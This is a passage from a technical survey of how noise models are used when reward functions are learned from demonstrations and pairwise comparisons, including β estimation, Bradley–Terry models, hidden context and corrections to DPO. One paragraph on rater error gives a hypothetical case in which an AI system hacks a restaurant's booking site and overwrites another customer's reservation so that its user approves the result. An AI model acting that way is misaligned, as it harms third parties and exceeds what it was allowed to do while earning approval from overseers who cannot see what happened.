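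The demonstrators were an optimal agent and five biased ones, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without Boltzmann noise. They moved around 14-by-14 grids. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned by maximizing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible, averaged separately over the six noisy demonstrators and the six noiseless ones.

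| Planner used for inference | Demonstrators without Boltzmann noise | Demonstrators with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network adjusted from an optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network adjusted without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |

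When the demonstrators had no Boltzmann noise, learning the planner was no better on average than assuming optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent often still ends up at the best location, and the estimator only needs to find that location. Learning helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where training on known rewards achieved about 99% of the maximum reward, compared with about 76% for assuming Boltzmann choice.

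They conclude that the harm from the network's inaccuracy as a planner outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The first column supports this, since the exact planner did better than any network, but the second doesn't, because the exact planner lost half the reward when its noise model was wrong.

The network without an optimal start illustrates the impossibility result. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the network with the optimal start. Yet the reward it inferred was almost useless, so an analyst who chose between the two networks by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one.

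The assumption of consistent planning is also strong, because Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. They used only simulated demonstrators.

### Estimating β from tasks with known rewards

A less ambitious approach is to keep the Boltzmann formula and learn only β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and decisions about when to stop a robot. They asked for feedback on *calibration tasks*, in which the person pursues a reward that the analyst already knows. β is then the only unknown, and the analyst can estimate it by maximum likelihood.

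In simulations with Boltzmann choosers, β was fitted to feedback given five times on each of four calibration rewards. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the choosers were very noisy.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The result that a wrong β only rescales the reward assumes unlimited data and a reward whose scale is free. With few observations, β also determines how strongly each choice counts against what the analyst already believes. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that the river road is better than the high street by one unit, and gives a 10% chance that it is worse by one unit. The commuter then takes the high street once. With β = 1, the assistant is still 77% sure that the river road is better. With β = 5, its confidence falls to 6%, so one mistaken choice can reverse its belief.

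Ghosal and colleagues also claim to prove that if a person is optimal, the true reward maximises the likelihood for any assumed β. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails in general. For example, if the true difference in reward between two routes is 1, a reward function with a difference of 5 makes the person's correct choice more likely. The case for erring towards a low β therefore rests mainly on their simulations and on the danger of overconfidence.

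Fitting β can partly compensate for a bias that the model leaves out. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it improved the estimates for agents that discounted the future too steeply and for agents that cared mostly about the best moment of an episode. It didn't help with optimistic agents, because their best-fitting β varied with the reward, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks didn't work for other rewards. With extremely short-sighted agents, the Boltzmann model fitted well and β was stable, but the reward was still hard to estimate because many different rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

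In a further test, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparison questions. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost optimally. This suggests that a single β for every kind of feedback is a poor assumption, though the sample was tiny. A fitted β measures how noisy the choices are but doesn't show whether the noise is in the preferences or the actions.

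### Separating each demonstrator's taste and precision

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model both kinds of variation. In their method, IRLEED, all demonstrators share a reward with weights θ on known features. Demonstrator $i$ acts on the weights $\theta + \varepsilon_i$ and has precision $\beta_i$:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q^{\text{soft}}_{\theta+\varepsilon_i}(s,a)\big).$$

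The deviation $\varepsilon_i$ is preference noise that persists across all of one person's choices, like the perturbations of the like-minded teachers. The precision $\beta_i$ sets the level of action noise, but because the formula uses soft Q-values, it can also describe new taste shocks at each choice.

The estimator starts with a guess for θ and for each demonstrator's $\varepsilon_i$ and $\beta_i$, then computes the policy these values imply for each demonstrator. It compares the average feature totals under that policy with those in the demonstrator's demonstrations. It then changes $\varepsilon_i$ to reduce that demonstrator's mismatch, and changes θ to reduce the sum of all demonstrators' mismatches, weighted by $\beta_i$. If the predicted policy has a higher average return than the demonstrations under the demonstrator's estimated reward, the estimator lowers $\beta_i$.

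However, the behaviour depends only on the product of precision and tastes, $\beta_i(\theta + \varepsilon_i)$. Suppose this product is 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben, both for a minute saved and for a traffic light avoided. Ann may have the same tastes as Ben and be three times as precise, or she may be equally precise and care three times as much about both features. If Ann's products are instead 3 and 1 and Ben's are 1 and 3, precision alone can't explain the difference, so their tastes must differ. The data can therefore show that two people make different trade-offs, but not whether one cares more or errs less.

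The shared reward θ is even less certain. Adding any amount to θ and subtracting it from every $\varepsilon_i$ leaves all the products unchanged, so every value of θ can fit equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the learned shared reward could be zero, with each demonstrator's reward consisting entirely of their deviation. They discourage this by penalising large deviations, which pulls θ towards what the demonstrators have in common, including any bias that most of them share.

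The data also can't show whether a deviation is a mistake. Beliaev and Pedarsani describe it as an error in estimating the true reward, but a preference for quiet streets would also produce a deviation.

In tests on a grid with 121 combinations of precision and bias, IRLEED produced policies that performed 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. The gain was largest when demonstrators chose precisely but pursued biased rewards. A model with only a separate β for each person can't represent this bias. All the demonstrators followed IRLEED's own model exactly, so the tests show what the method can do when its assumptions hold.

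In Lunar Lander, IRLEED learned from recordings of imprecise and biased simulated pilots and earned 1.34 times the return of the best demonstrator. The same learning algorithm without the demonstrator model earned 0.81 times the best demonstrator's return, and an earlier method that allows for differences in precision but not in reward earned 0.84 times. With clean demonstrations, all three performed about equally well.

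The gains were smaller in Atari games that mixed simulated and human play. In Qbert, Beliaev and Pedarsani report an average score of 9,336 with IRLEED and 8,182 without the demonstrator model. The human recordings also had different colours and sampling rates from the simulated ones, so the improvement may come as much from handling mismatched recordings as from handling human error.

Most of these results measure performance, which can improve even if the recovered reward is wrong. Beliaev and Pedarsani examine the recovered reward only on the grid and give no guarantee that IRLEED estimates it better than ordinary IRL.

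### Agents that are still learning

Some choices that look like errors are experiments. A commuter who has just moved to a city may try a slow road because they don't yet know how slow it is. A model with a fixed β would treat this choice as noise, but the way the commuter explores can reveal how good each road turned out to be.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied this in *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The analyst sees the choices but not the rewards. One of their demonstrators tries all the options in turn and permanently drops an option once its average falls far enough below the best. Over $T$ rounds, in the version that explores least, it drops an option after $n$ tries if the shortfall is at least

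$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

An analyst who knows this rule can estimate the gap in reward between two options from when the agent drops one of them. Suppose a commuter follows the rule for 1,000 mornings, choosing between two roads whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Dropping a road after 100 tries of each implies a gap of about 0.74, while dropping it after 400 tries of each implies a gap of about 0.37.

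Reward estimates are more accurate when the agent explores more. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in an option's estimated reward can't in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the expected number of times the agent tries that option. Their estimators come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. An agent that quickly settles on the best option collects more reward, but its behaviour gives less information about the rewards of the other options.

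The analyst must know how the agent explores. If the constant in the rule is unknown, the estimator recovers only the ratios between the gaps. An agent might instead explore at random for a fixed period and then commit to whichever option looks best. It would also do well in the long run, but the analyst could not tell from its choices how much worse the other options are.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem arises generally for agents with *no regret*, meaning that their average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, approaches zero. An agent that always takes the same action has no regret whether that action is much better than the others or all the actions are equally good, and no estimator can tell these cases apart. An analyst can therefore use low regret to find an action that is about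 as good as the best, but not to find how good the other actions are.

The result is more favourable for an agent that makes Boltzmann choices based on its current estimates, if those estimates converge to the truth fast enough. An estimator can then invert the Boltzmann formula in the usual way, using the frequency of each action so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the estimate's average error approaches zero if every action's frequency stays well above zero. With several states, a similar estimator recovers Q-values.

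This agent keeps making Boltzmann errors even after it has learned the rewards, so its choices remain informative about them. The proof assumes that the analyst knows both β and the sum of the rewards. It shows that an agent's learning doesn't have to prevent reward estimation when the noise model is known, but it doesn't show how to learn that model.

A learning agent can even reveal preferences that an experienced one would not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A learner is more likely to press the same button again after getting the fruit they want, and more likely to switch after getting the other. An observer who sees the fruit can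 therefore infer the preference from whether the learner switches.

In another simulation, the candidate reward functions differed only by potential shaping. The true one could eventually be identified from a learner's choices, because the learner reacted to each reward as it arrived, but not from the experienced agent's choices.

Treating a learner as experienced wastes this information. On a grid with 25 possible rewards, doing so raised the probability of the true reward only slightly above the 4% it would have by chance, even after 181 episodes. An approximately correct model of learning often raised it to 20% or more. Giles and Chan found that the first episodes were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

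### Tests for where the noise lies

Watching people face the same choice repeatedly, such as at the same junction, can help distinguish stable departures from noise that varies each time. If 80% of commuters' choices favour the river road, a person's two choices will match 68% of the time if everyone has the same tastes and the noise is independent, but every time if the split comes from fixed individual tastes. The repeats should be inconspicuous, as in the card experiments, because people may remember their earlier answer and try to be consistent. This test can't distinguish a fixed taste from a fixed bias, or a temporary change in taste from a slip.

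Calibration tasks can help with both distinctions. If an experimenter pays a driver only for arriving early, and the driver cares more about the payment than about which roads they take, departures from the fastest route are probably errors. An error that recurs in the same situation suggests a bias. If the driver departs from the best route on 5% of paid trips but from their usual route on 20% of ordinary trips, varying tastes may explain some of the difference. The two rates are comparable only if the paid trips are about as difficult as the ordinary ones, with similar gaps between the routes. More basically, the method assumes people will adopt the reward they are given, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge.

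Observing an agent in several environments can distinguish between rewards that imply the same behaviour in one of them. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if the environments' transition probabilities differ suitably, the estimated reward is guaranteed to carry over to new environments, even if it isn't completely identified. A change of environment can also expose a wrong noise model, as when two of the roundabout's exits closed. But no set of environments can distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward.

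Response times can help distinguish a weak preference from a strong one with frequent lapses, because people tend to decide more slowly when two options seem almost equally good. If two commuters each take the slower road on 20% of mornings, and one hesitates every time while the other decides at once, the first is more likely to be nearly indifferent. Ballard and McClure, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that modelling response times together with choices makes the parameters of learning models easier to identify. But a quick choice may come from habit, and a slow one from a difficult calculation, so the analyst still needs a model of how preferences and errors affect response times.

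## How does the noise model matter when rewards are learned from comparisons?

Developers of language models mostly learn rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a numerical score, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

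Most of this work assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two answers, a rater prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1. σ is also the distribution function of the difference between two independent Gumbel shocks, so the formula again fits both raters who make errors and raters whose tastes vary.

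### Three reasons for a 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of labels favour answer A over answer B. The Bradley–Terry model then estimates that A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. How to interpret this difference depends on why the labels disagree.

| Source of disagreement | What the 70% shows |
|---|---|
| Random slips: everyone prefers A, but 30% of labels are wrong whatever the answers | A is better by an unknown amount |
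| Errors that become likelier as the answers get closer in quality | A is better by 0.85, if the errors are logistic |
| Real differences: 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and nobody errs | How many people prefer A, but not how strongly |

In the last case, the fitted gap of 0.85 reflects how many people prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it. If the 70% majority prefer A by 1 unit and the minority prefer B by 5, the average preference for A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so B is better on average. If the majority prefer A by 5 and the minority prefer B by 1, the average is +3.2, so A is better on average, but the fitted gap is still 0.85.

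Additional labels can separate the three explanations. Asking each rater twice reveals stable differences in taste, as with the commuters' repeated choices. Replacing B with a much worse answer should remove most errors caused by the answers being close in quality, but it leaves the rate of random slips at 30%.

Some errors cause no disagreement between raters. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagines a user asking an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking site and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves. Other raters who saw only the reservation would approve too, and under a Bradley–Terry model, their agreement would imply a strong preference.

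### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80% of users lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20, mentioning it is worth 3.2 units on average, but the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

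They prove that when there is hidden context, data is unlimited and all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average probability of winning against the others. This is equivalent to a well-known voting rule, the *Borda count*. An answer's rank can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data compare only A and B, A gets the higher fitted reward. When comparisons with C are added, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C. B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats C, for an average of 70%. The fitted reward is now about 0.31 higher for B than for A, although everyone's preference between A and B is unchanged.

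Raters can exploit this. If the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B wins only 40% of its comparisons and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to create such incentives to misreport.

Like other pseudo-true rewards, the fitted reward also depends on which choices are in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example, if A were compared with B ten times as often as either is compared with C, the fit would put A 0.31 above B instead of below it.

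They also show that the Bradley–Terry model can fit perfectly for reasons unrelated to rater error. This happens if a developer draws the winning answers from one source and the losing answers independently from another. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the winning answers and its frequency among the losing ones.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If the answers' values vary around their averages across contexts independently and with the same distribution, then under mild conditions the fitted rewards rank the answers by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can guarantee this ranking from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are.

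They partially address this by estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested the method on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. The observed text explained 53% of the estimated variation in reward, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on only one kind of label. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring answers by the low end of an estimated distribution reduced this to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. Without this scoring method, the new models did slightly worse than the standard one. The estimated spread depends on the assumed form of the distribution, since the impossibility result still applies.

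### What it takes to recover the average preference

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study what extra data would reveal average preferences. They build on a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues that one comparison per person can be too little, even with an unlimited number of people. Aiyer and Shao assume that each person makes Bradley–Terry errors with a known β, so how often a person errs reveals how strongly they prefer one option.

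Suppose β is 5, 70% of people prefer A by 0.3, and 30% prefer B by 1. B is better by 0.09 on average, but 57% of labels favour A. To detect this, the analyst can ask each person about the same pair $d$ times. If A wins $W$ times, one of Aiyer and Shao's estimators scores the preference as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

The average score approaches the average preference as $d$ grows. In this example it first has the right sign at $d = 21$.

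Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the analyst wants to detect, and that no method can do better. Averaging each person's maximum-likelihood estimate, restricted to the possible range, can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ².

Real data sets rarely have so many repeats. One data set from LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. A person who is asked the same question 21 times would also probably remember their earlier answers, which would violate the assumption of independent errors. A person who never errs gives the same label every time, however weak their preference.

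*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of rater in a mixed group requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses how long raters take to answer. It assumes that evidence builds up faster when a preference is stronger, and that the rater answers once the evidence reaches a boundary. It also assumes the same boundary for everyone, so it would underestimate the strength of a cautious rater's preferences.

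### Do raters judge summed reward or regret?

Before choosing a noise model, an analyst has to decide which quantity the noise affects. When raters compare short clips of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they judge the *partial return*, the sum of rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available:

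$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the hard Q-value and $V$ is its maximum over actions. Both models put their quantity into the same logistic formula.

Suppose a driver is ten minutes from home and each minute of driving has a reward of −1. One clip shows two minutes of driving towards home, and another shows two minutes of driving away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. The first clip has no regret and the second has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of labels will favour the first. If raters judge regret, an analyst who assumes partial return can fit the 98% only by inferring that the two minutes of driving away have a total reward 4 units lower than the two minutes of driving towards home.

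Knox and colleagues prove that if raters follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips determine which policies are optimal, even without noise. They give three situations in which the partial-return model can fail to do this:

- *Labels without noise.* Suppose a gamble pays either −10 or a prize with equal probability, and the safe option pays 0. Raters rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if it is 11. Noise could help here, because error rates can reveal the sizes of the gaps.
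- *Tasks that can end at different times.* Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons of equally long clips. But it turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal.
- *Clips of a single step.* These comparisons contain no information about the discount factor.

In the human study, people learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then compared clips of a van's movements. After the researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The average test loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typically giving the choice people made a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret therefore predicted people's choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them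 well.

Both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on a large share of the preferences. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. The participants knew the rewards and had practised the game, which probably helped them recognise good decisions. Raters with less expertise may not know what the best behaviour would have been.

The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, have no chance events and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the answer is the whole task. If the conversation continues, a rater might also consider how it would go after each answer.

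### Errors that depend on the options

The share of wrong labels does not reliably indicate how much harm they do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend it studied persisted, with a slightly looser fit. Most such errors occur on pairs with similar rewards, and the estimator assumes the correct noise model.

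*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied labelling errors that depend on features of the clips. A program labelled clips of simulated robots by their true reward, and the researchers reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. They then trained each robot with RIME, which filters out or reverses labels that strongly contradict the current reward model. The table shows the robots' average true reward per episode.

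| Robot and reversed labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, pairs where the reward model was least certain | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker, random pairs | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, pairs of similar clips | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |

Each figure averages only five runs, and many of the differences at 10% and 20% are smaller than the variation between runs. At 40%, reversing the labels on uncertain pairs almost completely prevented learning on HalfCheetah. RIME detects suspect labels by their disagreement with its reward model's predictions, but when the model predicts that either option is about equally likely to be preferred, neither label disagrees strongly with the prediction.

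These errors differ from Bradley–Terry errors, although both occur on close pairs. A Bradley–Terry rater gets a close pair wrong at most half the time, whereas this program got every selected pair wrong. It also selected the pairs using the reward model being trained, which a human rater couldn't do.

For Walker, confusing similar clips did less harm than random errors when error rates were high. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so mislabelling them does little harm. They saw something similar when a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labelled images of a pole balancing on a cart. It got 46% of labels wrong, mostly on similar images, yet the trained agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 after the same share of random errors. Two larger versions made far fewer errors, but their agents did worse than agents trained with as many random errors.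 The larger versions had only one run each.

RIME was often not the best method. In 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, it did not come first, even though the other methods had no procedure for handling wrong labels.

### Adjusting β for biased raters

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice. The method then sets

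$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls.

Their main data set contains questions designed to elicit 29 biases. For each question they created three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer. With any single positive β, the biased answer gets the higher reward because three quarters of the labels favour it. With separate values of β, the correct answer gets the higher reward if the β of its one label is more than three times the β of each of the other three.

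| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, fixed β | about 1.7% |
| Biased labels, β set by the judge | 67.6% |

The method works by making a few trusted labels outweigh many suspect ones. If every rater had chosen the biased answer, a low β would weaken the evidence for that answer but not reverse it. An earlier example had the same problem, where many bad demonstrators with a low β outweighed a single good demonstrator.

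The improvement therefore depends on how accurately the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than after training with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the share was at most one point higher. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some biases it consistently mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one.

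The researchers generated all the labels themselves, and every question had a known best answer. When people disagree about values, this kind of judge could discount sincere preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and argue for restricting the method to situations where psychologists have established that people choose less rationally.

### Which corrections work under which noise?

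Several corrections modify *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when training began. It then puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula.

**Random flips at a known rate.** If a fraction ε of labels are reversed at random, the probability of a recorded preference for A is

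$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \varepsilon\,\sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big).$$

An estimator that uses this formula recovers the right gap if ε is correct. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same goal by changing the loss. Let $\ell$ be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $\ell'$ the loss for its reverse. Their method, rDPO, minimises

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

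which on average equals the loss on the correct labels. An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two terms instead of subtracting them.

If raters prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of their labels are then flipped, 74% of the recorded labels favour A.

| Loss | Fitted gap (true gap 2.20) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.59 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 2.20 |

Flipped preference labels shrink the estimated reward gap between the two options being compared, and cDPO shrinks it further. rDPO corrects for the flips, but its estimates have greater variance. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on its estimation error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is 1.7 when 20% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are.

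**Random flips at an unknown rate.** *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses for which the loss on the correct label, $\ell$, and the loss on the flipped label, $\ell'$, always add up to the same constant $K$. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the expected loss is $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell + \varepsilon K$, so the same reward minimises it for any ε below one half. The analyst doesn't need to know ε, but the method guarantees only that the reward ranks the answers in the right order. The result extends to raters who err more often when the better answer is in one position than in the other. It wouldn't cover a rater whose errors depend on the content, such as one who favours long answers.

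**Unknown error distribution.** The logistic curve may be the wrong way to turn reward differences into choice probabilities. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) trains a policy without specifying the curve. The method assumes that a single number for each comparison captures everything about the answers that affects the choice. If raters are biased towards long answers, length would become part of that number.

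A single flip rate is not enough when the chance of a flip depends on the answers being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary from one comparison to the next. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) estimate a weight for each label, which can reduce the label's influence or reverse it. They measured two kinds of error in simulations where the reward was a weighted sum of features, averaging each over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

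| Method | Random flips: total error | Random flips: error in direction | Feature-dependent flips: total error | Feature-dependent flips: error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The corrections mainly repaired the scale of the reward. Feature-dependent flips also distorted its direction (the ratios between the weights), and neither correction reduced that distortion much.

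A single label is weak evidence of whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true rewards, and thought a label had a 50% chance of being flipped, would have a probability of $1/(1+e^{g})$ of misjudging whether it had been, where $g$ is the reward gap between the two answers. That probability is 30% for a gap of 0.85 and 3% for a gap of 3.5.

They also trained a small language model on real comparisons after randomly flipping some of the labels. They then used a separate reward model to measure how often the small model's answers beat those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels.

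| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, true rate known | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true rate known | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than no correction and rDPO did better, as the arithmetic above would suggest. PLC-DPO, a rival method that also adjusts each label separately, did as well as Luo and colleagues' method even though it corrected flipped and unflipped labels equally. Both also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. Much of their advantage may therefore come from something other than finding the flipped labels.

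Correcting for flipped labels can make estimates worse when people really do have different preferences. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, with no errors, an analyst who assumes that 20% of labels are flipped would raise the fitted reward gap from 0.85 to 1.61. The model would then predict that 83% of people prefer A, because it would treat more than two fifths of the minority's labels as mistakes.

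## How do estimators trade accuracy against computation?

When a rater compares two finished answers, an estimator can calculate the probability of the label directly from their rewards. Sequences of decisions take more computation because the probability of each choice depends on Q-values, which depend on everything the agent might do later. The obvious method therefore solves a planning problem for every candidate reward, and a search may go through thousands of candidates.

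The simplest way to solve a planning problem is to guess the value of every state and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Rawat and Rust estimate that each pass takes about $|A||S|^2$ operations for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ. Reducing the error by a factor of a million can take about 130 passes when γ is 0.9, but about 46,000 when γ is 0.9997, a daily discount factor that corresponds to roughly 10% a year.

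*Policy iteration* needs far fewer rounds. Each round calculates the value of following the current policy forever, by solving $|S|$ linear equations, and then improves the policy. Solving the equations takes about $|S|^3$ operations, so ten times as many states require a thousand times as many operations. If six variables describe the commuter's situation and each has ten levels, there are a million states, and one round takes about $10^{18}$ operations. Richard Bellman called the exponential growth in the number of states as variables are added the *curse of dimensionality*.

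### The price of each noise model

Gumbel shocks are popular partly because they require little computation. The formulas for the softmax probabilities and the soft maximum take only a few operations per state.

Normal shocks have no such formulas. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) shows that each choice probability is instead an integral over the differences between shocks. With five actions, the integral covers four correlated differences, and the computer must approximate it in every state and for every candidate reward. This extra computation would add little accuracy for the commuter's three evening routes, where both kinds of shock gave almost the same probabilities.

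Shocks that persist from one step to the next require even more computation. An agent who is in a hurry now can expect to be in a hurry at the next junction, so the shock becomes part of the state. If each of three actions has a persistent shock with ten levels, there are a thousand times as many states, and a round of policy iteration takes a billion times as long. Rawat and Rust describe one alternative, simulating the hidden shocks together with the reward parameters.

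With action noise, an estimator avoids these integrals because it can find the hard Q-values by ordinary planning and then apply the Boltzmann formula. If each move has a certain outcome, a shortest-path algorithm finds these values very quickly.

Trembles also require little computation, but they provide less information about the reward. In O'Briant's simulations on five-by-five grids, agents took the best action 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random, which left the reward only partly identified. Replacing this noise with preference shocks solved the problem. O'Briant also adapted a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng to preference shocks. The method adjusts the reward until simulated agents visit each kind of cell about as often as the expert does. The adapted version was slightly less accurate than maximum likelihood but ran up to 27 times faster.

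### Solving the problem for every candidate

Rust's *nested fixed point* estimator is the standard for precision. It has an outer loop that searches over rewards and an inner loop that plans:

1. Pick a candidate reward.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for its Q-values.
3. Convert the Q-values into choice probabilities and calculate the likelihood of the data.
4. Move to a reward with a higher likelihood, and repeat until no improvement remains.

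This is maximum likelihood, so if the model is right, the estimator is *efficient*, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The computational burden comes from step 2. Step 4 adds to it because the search requires calculating how the likelihood changes with each parameter. Oğuz and Bray (2026) point out in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this traditionally means solving another set of linear equations for each parameter.

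### Estimating the choice probabilities first

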